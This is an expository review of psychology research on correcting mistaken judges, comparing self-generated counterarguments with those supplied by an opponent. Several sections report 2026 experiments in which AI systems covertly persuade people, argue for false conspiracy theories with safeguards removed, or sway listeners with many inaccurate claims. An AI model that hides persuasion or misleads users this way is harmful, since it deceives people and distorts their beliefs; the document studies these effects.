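Outside the laboratory, the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Stephen Hoch (1985) asked MBA students to predict the timing and number of their job offers and their starting salaries. Those who listed reasons things might not go well made much more accurate predictions. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 trial lawyers to set a minimum goal for one of their own cases and estimate their chances of achieving it. Lawyers who listed reasons they might fail before making their estimate were not significantly more accurate than those who listed them afterward. The researchers suggest that people with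 a greater stake in the outcome may be harder to debias. Most judges in a dispute have no such stake, although they may acquire one after announcing a view.

Reducing people's bias does not always help them find the answer. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, participants tried to discover the rules behind sequences of card plays. Those told to disconfirm their own hypotheses made fewer plays that merely confirmed them, but they did not discover significantly more rules than the control group. People did discover more when they were also told to generate several hypotheses, or when a partner tried to prove them wrong. Doubting a wrong rule seems to be of limited use to someone who has no other rule to try. A judge choosing between two answers has an advantage here, because the alternative is already given.

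### How asking for counterarguments can backfire

People tend to judge a case by how easily arguments for it come to mind. In a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The first group had more evidence of assertiveness, but they had struggled to find it.

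Asking people for many counterarguments can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once one knows how something turned out, that one could have foreseen it. They asked some people for ten ways in which events might have gone differently, which people found hard, and this made the bias worse. Two later experiments concerned belief perseverance, in which people go on believing a reported outcome after learning that the report was false. People who had listed many reasons for an alternative outcome held on to the false report more than people who had listed few, and more than people in the usual version of the experiment. Those who had listed many reasons for the false report stopped believing it. These results suggest that asking confident judges for many reasons why they are right might weaken their confidence more than asking for many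 reasons why they are wrong.

Walter and Cohen reported a similar result in research on resisting persuasion: more counterarguing can produce less resistance. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004) found that generating alternatives reduced bias when people found it easy. The benefit carried over to unrelated judgments, but only among people with a low need for structure.

These results seem to conflict with those from the car experts, who tended to lower their estimates more when they listed more arguments, and with Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, in which people listed every reason they could think of. But neither study asked for a particular number. The car experts stopped when they ran out of arguments, so none of them fell short. Being asked for ten makes the search feel difficult, even to a judge who has found three good objections.

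The difficulty of finding counterarguments can be a useful signal when judges aren't told how many to find. The car experts found an average of 2.67 arguments against the high guess but only 1.33 against the low guess, which was close to what they thought the car was worth. If objections are harder to find when a view is right, a judge who looks for them and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident. Requiring ten objections removes this signal, because almost every judge will struggle to find that many. The signal is also misleading when the judge knows little about the subject, since objections will then be hard to find whether or not the view is right.

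In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in total, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found that people who imagined being someone on the other side before writing arguments for that side became less receptive to it, and changed their attitudes less, than people who just wrote the arguments. The researchers' explanation is that people who imagine an opponent write the arguments they think that opponent would make. These arguments appeal to the opponent's values rather than the writer's, so they do not persuade the writer.

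The experiments measured openness and attitude change, and the explanation depends on values, so the effect may be weaker in disputes over facts. Still, imagining an opponent seems to interfere with self-persuasion, which relies on people choosing the reasons they find convincing. A judge would probably do better to ask what would make them doubt their own view than to ask what the other side would say.

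### Objections the judge cannot find

Some people struggle to argue against their own answers, even when explicitly told to. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, 66 paid volunteers answering simple questions had to write a reason against their answers, and 11 of them wrote only or mostly reasons in favor. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration remained significant with them included.

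The objections people find depend on what they already believe. The car experts had more to say against the high guess because it was far from their own estimates of the car's value, which averaged about 3,000 marks. The independent expert's figures were 3,300 and 4,500, so the car experts' average was too low by either figure. If 4,500 was the right value, most of their arguments were against the guess that was closer to the truth. Searching for objections can make a judge's verdict more consistent with everything the judge knows, but it can't correct the judge's mistaken beliefs.

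Experimenters can make the search for counterarguments easier by supplying some of the content. Siebert and Siebert told participants that the opposite hypothesis might be true and gave them an example, then asked for at least three arguments for it. This should make people less likely to give up, but it also means that some of the correction comes from the experimenter. Judges still need someone else to supply facts they don't know, such as the existence of Concorde.

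## Experiments in which an opponent supplies the counterarguments

An opponent can give a judge facts that the judge could never have found alone, but the judge still has to accept them. Judges may look for flaws in an objection, distrust whoever makes it, or resent being pressured. Psychologists have mostly studied these kinds of resistance separately, often with arguments that came from neutral researchers or had no stated author. In several large experiments from 2026, AI systems instructed to persuade argued against what people already believed, which is closer to facing a real opponent.

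### Biased assimilation and backfire

In 1979, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, and each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that readers accept with little thought an argument that fits their beliefs, but search their memory for material to undermine one that conflicts with them. The material they find lowers their opinion of the argument. If so, readers should take longer to read unwelcome arguments and have more thoughts about them, most of them refutations.

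Edwards and Smith had 54 students read two short arguments on each of seven issues, one for each side. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because courts might sentence innocent people to death. They told students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they believed it. On five issues, students with strong views rated the argument against their position about half as strong as the argument for it, and spent significantly longer reading the opposing argument. Students then had three minutes to list their thoughts about one conclusion from each issue. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more refutations than those who agreed. There was no reliable bias on the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood-alcohol checks.

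The arguments had no author, so distrust of the source cannot explain the low ratings. Some extra scrutiny is reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief also has grounds to expect a flaw in an argument against it. But readers start looking for flaws because the conclusion is unwelcome, whether or not the argument is bad, and a determined reader can find something wrong with most short arguments. A judge who reads this way comes up with rebuttals that the favored advocate would otherwise have to make.

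A person who rates an argument as weak may still be moved by it. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people online and got similar results. The table uses scales from −8 to 8 for each study, and positive numbers favor capital punishment or the study that found it deters crime.

| Measure | 1979, supporters | 1979, opponents | Replication, supporters | Replication, opponents |
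|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted the pro-deterrence study seemed | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| How much more convincing it seemed | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support after both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Guess and Coppock object to the conclusion people drew from these numbers because everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group of supporters who had read something else. The 118 people were part of a larger experiment that randomly varied the evidence, with people reading zero, one or two reports on each side. Each report that found no deterrent effect lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and each report that found one raised liberals' belief by 0.30 points. Conservatives began much more favorable to capital punishment than liberals did, so both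 groups moved against their initial leaning.

Support for capital punishment itself changed less. Each report against deterrence lowered support by 0.26 points among conservatives, while reports in favor had no measurable effect on liberals. People seem to accept an unwelcome fact more readily than the policy it supports, which is encouraging for efforts to correct a judge in a factual dispute.

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the American invasion. Researchers worried that if this backfire effect were common, opponents would often entrench the errors they meant to correct. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that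 backfired. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, videos against an increase lowered the wage that Democrats preferred by $1.38, and videos in favor raised the wage that Republicans preferred by $0.80. Guess and Coppock found one apparent backlash, among people who cared little about gun control, but it was only marginally significant and was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

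Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found the same combination of biased ratings and sensible changes of opinion. They had 124 students read six arguments for one policy, six against another, and three on each side of a third. The students preferred arguments that agreed with them, but their opinions moved toward whichever side they had read, and the balanced set did not change the average opinion. Arguments that a student rated highly tended to shift that student's opinion, whether or not the student had agreed with them beforehand.

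These experiments suggest that outright backfire is rare, but they cannot show whether people moved as far as the evidence warranted. Someone who gives every objection half its proper weight will still move in the right direction. In the worked model, however, such a judge who began 70% confident in the wrong answer would end at 52% and still choose it.

### Sources with something to gain

Lee Ross, who co-wrote the 1979 study, used the term reactive devaluation for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In a Cold War experiment by Ross and colleagues, people in the San Francisco area heard about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When they believed that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80% when they believed it came from unnamed analysts and 44% when they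 believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) found that Israeli Jews thought less of a peace plan written by Israel's government when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

Distrust of an opponent is a bigger problem in negotiation than for a judge in a dispute. An adversary's offer is evidence about who would gain from it, so people who know little about nuclear weapons can reasonably be suspicious of an arms proposal that Gorbachev favors. An objection in a debate carries much less of this information, because everybody knows that the opponent would raise any objection that might work. But the judge still loses something by discounting a sound objection that they could have checked.

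Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, measured how much influence a claim keeps once people learn that its source had a vested interest. In the first experiment, 292 people read invented news stories. In one, a health researcher says that a blood-pressure drug also relieves menopause symptoms. A gynecologist then reveals that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer, says that the claim is false, or does both. Readers then answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause, and Ecker and colleagues scored their reliance on the claim from 0 to 10.

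| What the story contained | Reliance on the claim | Share of the claim's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | – |
| The claim and the conflict of interest | 5.17 | 62% |
| The claim and a correction | 4.62 | 82% |
| The claim, the conflict of interest and a correction | 4.17 | 98% |
| No claim | 4.11 | – |

The last column gives each drop as a share of the gap between the unchallenged claim and the story without the claim. About 38% of the claim's influence remained after readers learned that its source had a hidden interest, even though the text also told them to disregard the claim. In a second experiment with 564 people, 44% remained when the source was a person and 37% when it was a media outlet.

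A judge who gave an opponent's objections a weight of about 40% would do no better than the judge in the worked model who found 40% of the objections alone. But an opponent is only loosely comparable to the researcher in the story. The researcher had concealed the funding, which suggests dishonesty, whereas an advocate's interest is known. The researcher also gave no reasons that readers could assess, so they could rely only on trust. An opponent who gives checkable reasons should do better.

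The experiment also shows why source derogation is a poor way to correct judges. The gynecologist's remark about funding worked without addressing whether the drug relieved symptoms, and it would presumably have worked as well against a true claim. The correction at least concerned the drug, although readers had to take it on trust too.

Discrediting a source does not always reduce belief in its claims. In an earlier study that Ecker and colleagues describe, pointing to a scientist's conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims did, but calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. Another study found that discrediting the people who spread misinformation about vaccines did not change readers' beliefs about vaccines.

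People can also discount an interested source too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When the estimators were told this, they discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' greater exaggeration, and their errors grew. An opponent who expects to be discounted may likewise exaggerate more, and a judge who allows only for ordinary bias will discount the argument too little.

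In a two-sided debate, both advocates have the same kind of interest, so the discounts a judge applies to their arguments cancel out if the judge has no initial opinion. But if the judge already leans toward the wrong answer, giving every argument less weight leaves them closer to their initial view, and so more likely to remain wrong.

### Reactance

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance explains this kind of resistance as an attempt to restore a threatened freedom. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported a model that treats reactance as a single reaction in which anger and negative thoughts about the message are closely intertwined. A judge in this state would both resent the objection and argue against it, so reactance partly overlaps with the process that Edwards and Smith described.

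People do seem to feel this kind of pressure when somebody tries to change their political views. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examined reactions to political outreach in the United States and Britain. Attempts to persuade made people feel that their freedom was under threat (b = 0.87 in the United States and 0.79 in Britain) and made the outreach seem less acceptable. They also made people less willing to take part, although the American result fell just short of significance. That reluctance matters in politics, where people can walk away, but a judge has already agreed to listen, so the relevant question is whether feeling threatened makes the judge's opinion harder to change.

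Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) compared hidden with open persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued, without disclosing that it was doing so, against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally over eight weeks. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

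If reactance were strong, hiding the attempt to persuade should have helped. But the hidden chatbot also had to wait for the topic to arise, which may have been rare, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The result therefore shows that people can recognize an attempt to persuade them and still change their views a lot, but not that openness makes persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That limit matters less for a judge, who has to hear the arguments.

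In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) isolated the effect of knowing about the attempt to persuade. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it at an average of 82 out of 100. An AI system then argued against the theory. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
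|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| People knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Instructions to the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Instructions to the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Instructions to the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Warning people or calling the conversation a debate did not detectably weaken the effect, whereas removing the facts cut it by about two thirds. The warning comes closest to a test of reactance, but each comparison could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. The credible interval for the warning ran from about 6 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. Reactance could therefore have reduced the AI's influence by a fair amount, but probably not by most of it.

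A second experiment tested whether people need to be able to answer back, as Mercier's theory suggests. Among 903 people, a conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, and the difference between the two was not quite reliable. A single written message seems to keep much of an opponent's value, at least when the writer knows what the reader thinks and why. A debater writing for an unknown judge would not know this.

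Listeners also showed little sign of hardening their views against the strongest persuaders yet measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy by text with a human or an AI that argued for a position. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points relative to a chat about something else, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Some of them might have answered differently if simply asked again, but a general tendency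 to harden one's views would not produce these figures.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the influence of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading would matter little to a judge who gives a verdict at the end of the debate.

Strong political loyalties did not stop people from changing their views either. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points on a 100-point scale and made some Trump supporters view Kamala Harris more favorably. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which language models were more persuasive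 than standard campaign advertisements.

The same counterarguments might be less persuasive coming from a human opponent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to another participant and some to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the person had started with. People who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said there would be little point in trying to change an AI's position because it was fixed.

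The effect of believing that the opponent is an AI may depend on whether people can argue back. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the messages shifted opinion by almost ten points whatever the label. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to the opposing side when they thought an AI had written the message. The findings are compatible because openness is different from a change of opinion. Together they suggest that people resist human opponents at least as much as they resist AI persuaders.

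### Persuasion toward the wrong answer

These experiments don't show that opponents make judges more accurate. The political experiments used questions with no agreed answer, and in *Just the Facts* the AI always argued against a conspiracy theory. At best, the experiments measure *c* in the accuracy formula, the share of wrong judges whom an opponent corrects, but not *m*, the share of right judges whom an opponent misleads.

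In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI that was allowed to lie argued either for it or against it. The researchers classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so arguing for one usually meant arguing for the wrong answer. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o from which most safeguards had been removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9 and 11.9. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly with either version.

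In the first experiment, people also rated the AI that misled them as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger and more informative. They had named theories they found partly plausible, so an AI that endorsed one was agreeing with something they half believed. Biased assimilation therefore favored the falsehood.

The direction of persuasion did affect how far individuals moved. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, but only 7% did when it argued in favor. Many people became somewhat more open to a false theory, while fewer people gave one up but did so more completely. A judge who has to pick one answer is more likely to change the verdict after a large shift than a small one, so this difference somewhat favors the truth.

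Telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments made a much larger difference. In a third experiment, with 818 people, arguing against the theory under this instruction still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. When the AI argued for a theory, 5.9% of its checked claims were plainly false, compared with 22.8% for the same model without the instruction.

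By the formula, an opponent raises accuracy only if *a*, the share of judges who start out right, is less than *c*/(*c* + *m*). If the shifts in belief are roughly proportional to the shares of judges who would change their verdict, the AI without safeguards would help only when fewer than 47% of judges start out right, since 12.1/(12.1 + 13.6) = 0.47. The threshold would be 52% for the ordinary version and 71% for the version with the truth instruction. These figures are crude, because the participants were undecided and a shift in average belief is not a count of verdicts. Still, they suggest that an opponent who is free to lie will usually lower the accuracy of judges who are right most of the time.

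Listeners did little to make up for the persuaders' inaccuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved among 13 groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Holding it to human length and speed reduced this to about 12 and left it no more persuasive than the best debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and counterargue. A judge who cannot keep up would then be less resistant to both sound and specious objections.

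An opponent may also be better at creating doubt than at creating conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations on housing, immigration and economic policy in which an AI tried to weaken or strengthen people's views. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days but never raised it. This differs from the results on conspiracy theories, perhaps because undecided people have more room to move in both directions. Even if the verdict stays the same, doubt improves the logarithmic score of a judge who is confidently wrong and worsens the score of one who is confidently right.

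Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested a correction. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation, which rebutted its false claims one by one and included an authoritative statement that the AI had misled them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI argued for the theory. In a debate, a judge hears the accusation of misleading only from the other advocate, who has just as much reason to make it when the opponent's objection is true.

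## Experiments that compare the two directly

Experiments that test only one of the two methods use different questions, judges and measures, so their results are hard to compare. A few experiments include both people who produce arguments and people who receive them. In the most detailed recent one, supplied counterarguments worked much better, while in several older ones, arguments that people produced themselves worked better. Much seems to depend on how good the supplied arguments are and how hard people find it to produce their own.

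### A false report about firefighters

In their 2023 experiment, Siebert and Siebert tried to correct a belief that they had created. They asked 366 young adults, most of them in Britain, whether risk-taking firefighters do better at their job than cautious ones. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that attitude to risk makes no difference and higher numbers favored the risk-takers. They then read a page and a half about an invented study in which the risk-takers did better, and the average answer rose from 4.26 to 5.55. After the researchers admitted that they had made up the study, the average fell only to 5.10.

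The main analysis covered the 251 people whose opinion was still at least 0.2 points above where it had started. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups. One wrote at least three arguments that cautious firefighters do better, and another read three such arguments. A third read a warning about the tendency to cling to discredited beliefs, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. In the table, the remaining bias is the final opinion minus the opinion before the false report, and the last column gives each treatment's advantage over the control group in standard deviations.

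| Treatment | People | Opinion before the report | Opinion after the admission | Opinion after treatment | Remaining bias | Advantage over control (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 65 | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 1.19 | – |
| Wrote three counterarguments | 61 | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Read a warning about the bias | 65 | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Read three counterarguments | 60 | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | −0.12 | 1.36 |

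In Siebert and Siebert's experiment, writing counterarguments removed about a third of the bias, while reading them left no detectable bias. They tested each treatment only against the control group, but a rough comparison of writers with readers from their statistics gives a difference of 0.90 points (95% confidence interval about 0.55 to 1.25), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups differed in more than who thought of the arguments. The readers were also asked to think of further arguments, so their condition was closer to "both" than to "opponent only". The writers saw one example counterargument and the readers saw three, and the writers' opinions moved about a third as far relative to the control group (0.41 points against 1.31). If the example was as persuasive as each argument the readers saw, it could account for the whole effect of writing. Alternatively, the writers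 may have benefited mainly from the reminder that the study was invented, since the warning worked as well as writing did and contained no arguments about firefighters.

Siebert and Siebert also did not match the quality of the arguments. They could prepare good ones in advance, while the writers had to invent theirs on the spot about a job that few of them probably knew well. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some writers were unwilling to make the effort and others found it difficult, but they did not measure either. The topic probably mattered little to the participants, which may have put the writers at a disadvantage. Bernritter, van Ooijen and Müller (2017), in *Self-persuasion as marketing technique*, concluded from experiments on tipping that how well self-persuasion works depends on how involved people are with the behavior.

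The arguments that participants read came from researchers with no visible stake in the answer, although those researchers had just admitted to inventing a study. Readers would probably have discounted an advocate's arguments more, but those arguments would have to lose more than two thirds of their influence before writing did as well as reading. In the drug-company experiment by Ecker and colleagues, a claim kept 38% of its influence after readers learned of its source's hidden interest. At that rate, reading would still have moved opinion by 0.50 points, slightly more than writing did.

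A more serious problem is how the experiment judged correction. Everyone read the false report, so nobody knows how far the three counterarguments would have moved people who had not. The arguments were all on one side and might have lowered anyone's opinion. The readers may have ended near their starting point only because the report's lingering influence and that of the counterarguments cancelled out. Six arguments might have biased them in the other direction.

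In a follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert (2024) asked whether companies are more productive when staff work remotely, a question on which most participants already had opinions. They showed 876 people a made-up blog article that favored remote work, then admitted that it was made up. Among the 364 people who remained biased, the remaining bias was 1.41 points in the control group, 0.84 after a warning about clinging to discredited beliefs, 0.49 after three counterarguments based on real surveys and research, and 0.11 after the warning followed by the counterarguments. The remaining bias was similar whether people read arguments that office work is better (0.55) or that remote work is no better (0.44).

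No group in the follow-up wrote its own counterarguments, so the study cannot confirm that reading them works better than writing them. It does show that supplied counterarguments can leave a substantial bias when people already have views. Adding a warning to the counterarguments worked better than either remedy alone, unlike with the signs at the Dutch zoo, but the improvement over counterarguments alone was modest (0.38 points, p = 0.023). The warning told people about a weakness in their own thinking and did not ask them to produce anything, so a consider-the-opposite instruction might not add as much.

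### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

The arguments in a lawsuit come from parties who want to win, so judging a lawsuit is closer to judging a debate. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after its manager had him handcuffed for trespassing during a routine visit. The students predicted how many of 20 other students, acting as jurors, had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments and voted individually.

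Some of the people making predictions read the background and only one side's arguments, while others read the arguments from both sides. The researchers repeatedly told those who read one side that the jury had seen more than they had. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and most were easy to predict from it, so an attentive reader could have worked out much of what the missing side would say.

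In the first experiment, with 137 students, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. One-sided readers were also more confident. When asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides.

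Hearing both sides improved accuracy only a little. People who read both sides missed the jury's actual vote share by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points for those who read only the plaintiff's arguments and 18 for those who read only the defendant's. In a later experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering the arguments as lawyers. The gap between the two one-sided groups' predictions widened to nearly five votes, but the average error was 22 points for students who heard both sides and 24 for those who heard one, a difference that was not significant.

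A fourth experiment tested a simple reminder on 149 students, who read only one side of each case. Before predicting the votes, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Without the rating, the predictions of students who had read the plaintiff's arguments and those who had read the defendant's differed by 7.1 votes out of 20. With it, they differed by 2.7 votes.

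Students rated how strong they expected the missing side to be compared with the side they had read. This is a weaker exercise than consider-the-opposite, because they did not have to think of any arguments. They expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, with an average rating of 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from failing to consider the other side carefully, and much less from underestimating it. This fits the idea that a prompt helps judges use what they already know. Brenner and colleagues suggest that asking for specific counterarguments might reduce the bias further, but they did not test this.

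None of their experiments had some students rate the missing side and others hear it. The two can be roughly compared across experiments because the fourth reused two cases from the first. Students who had read both sides of those cases in the first experiment predicted 12.1 and 10.5 votes for the plaintiff. Compared with these figures, the one-sided predictions in the fourth experiment were off by an average of 3.7 votes without the rating and 2.4 with it. The rating therefore narrowed the gap between students who heard opposite sides by about 60%, but it moved their predictions only about a third of the way toward those of students who had heard both sides. These figures are only suggestive because the students came from different universities, San Jose State in the first experiment and Stanford in the fourth.

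The rating also moved some predictions the wrong way by this measure. In the second case, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 10.5 votes without the rating, the same as people who had read both sides, but 8.6 with it. A general prompt instructs people to allow for the other side's arguments but gives no information about how strong those arguments are in the case at hand.

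An opponent's arguments matter most in close disputes. In the first experiment, one-sided arguments distorted predictions most when the two sides were about equally persuasive (the correlation between the bias and the difference in persuasiveness was −0.75). However, the students had no settled opinion to overcome, since they leaned one way only because they had heard one side first. They also predicted other people's votes, so even a perfect prediction would not show that the jury was right.

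### Arguing alone or with an opponent

*Individual Difference and Debiasing Strategies in Thinking Biases and Attitude Polarization* (Wang, 2013), a doctoral dissertation at Temple University, compared objections that people were prompted to raise themselves with objections from a simulated opponent. Ninety-four people recruited online used a slider from 0 to 100 to give their opinions on consumer questions, such as whether higher prices mean higher quality. Wang measured how extreme each opinion was by its distance from 50.

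One group worked alone, first giving reasons for their view and then answering increasingly strong prompts to consider other views and challenge their own. A second group read opposing arguments four times, presented as if from members of an online forum, and had to answer them. A third group read arguments that agreed with them. Opinions became more extreme in the group that worked alone (from 25.6 to 28.0) and the group that read agreeing arguments (from 27.1 to 30.0), but more moderate in the group that answered opposing arguments (from 25.4 to 22.1). The difference between the three groups was barely significant (p = 0.049).

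Wang's experiment is some evidence that an opponent can moderate people who become more extreme when they question themselves. But the people who worked alone began by defending their view, which may have undone some of the benefit of challenging it. In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing a reason on each side helped less than writing only a reason against. Wang also measured extremity without regard to direction, so someone who moved from 80 to 20 would appear not to have changed.

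Before this exercise, the same people had read forum discussions on another question without replying. Their opinions became more moderate after they read four opposing statements (33.5 to 28.4) or a discussion with arguments on both sides (27.8 to 24.9), and more extreme after they read four agreeing statements (25.6 to 29.1). Reading opposing views therefore seemed to moderate people about as much as arguing against those views, although Wang did not compare the two directly. The people who read only opposing statements began with the most extreme views, so some of their movement may be regression to the mean.

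In another study in the dissertation, people who scored better on a test of logical reasoning tended to become more extreme and more confident after writing arguments for both sides. Wang suggests that they could build a better case by weighing more points. Capable judges who search for objections themselves may therefore strengthen their own view, which would be appropriate if the view is right and harmful if they find only weak objections.

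### Speakers, listeners and readers

Research on producing and receiving arguments began with role-playing in the 1950s, when Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to argue for positions they did not hold. In their 1954 experiment, as PsyBlog's *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds* describes it, people took turns giving talks on different topics while two others listened. Speakers tended to be more persuaded than listeners. In 1956, King and Janis compared people who improvised a talk with people who did not, and the improvisers changed their opinions more.

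The listeners heard the speakers' arguments, so content alone cannot easily explain why the speakers changed their opinions more. But Janis and King told their speakers which position to defend, which is a different task from looking for reasons to doubt one's own view. A speaker who has agreed to perform may also try harder than a judge who has only read an instruction.

Later studies gave mixed support for the advantage of producing arguments over reading them. William Watts reported in 1967 that opinion changes lasted longer when they came from writing than from reading. In two experiments reported in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing–Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972), people either improvised a speech or letter against their own view or read material against it. Improvisers did not generally change their attitudes more than readers, and they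 tended to think of more counterarguments to the position they were defending.

In Little's second experiment, improvising had an advantage only among people who had also been told to counterargue. Little suggested that role-playing may work better only when the person who asks for it seems to have benign intentions. If so, people can be suspicious of a request to produce arguments, just as they can be of arguments from others, and self-persuasion may provoke more reactance than its proponents expect. But Little proposed this explanation after seeing an unexpected result, so it needs an independent test.

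Effort does not seem to explain the whole advantage of self-generated arguments. In the experiment by Miller and Wozniak, outlining a lecture also took work but changed attitudes less than writing up one's own arguments. Students writing their own arguments could leave out any that did not convince them, so how well the arguments suited them may matter as much as who thought of them.

In research on resistance to persuasion, by contrast, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found in the early 1960s that reading refutations protected beliefs better than writing them. They studied beliefs that people almost never hear challenged, such as that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. Before an attack on such a belief, some people read refutations of arguments against it (passive refutation) and others wrote their own (active refutation). People who have never had to defend a belief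 have few arguments ready, which may also have held back the writers in the firefighter experiment.

The participants in McGuire's experiments were defending a belief they already held, whereas a judge who considers the opposite is trying to weaken their own. Both have difficulty finding arguments, but McGuire's participants wanted to succeed, and the judge may not.

### Giving the same arguments to writers and readers

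Yoking makes it easier to separate the effect of writing arguments from the effect of their content. The experimenter pairs each reader with a writer and gives the reader exactly the arguments that the writer produced. Both groups then have the same arguments, including the bad ones, so a difference between them must come from producing the arguments instead of reading them.

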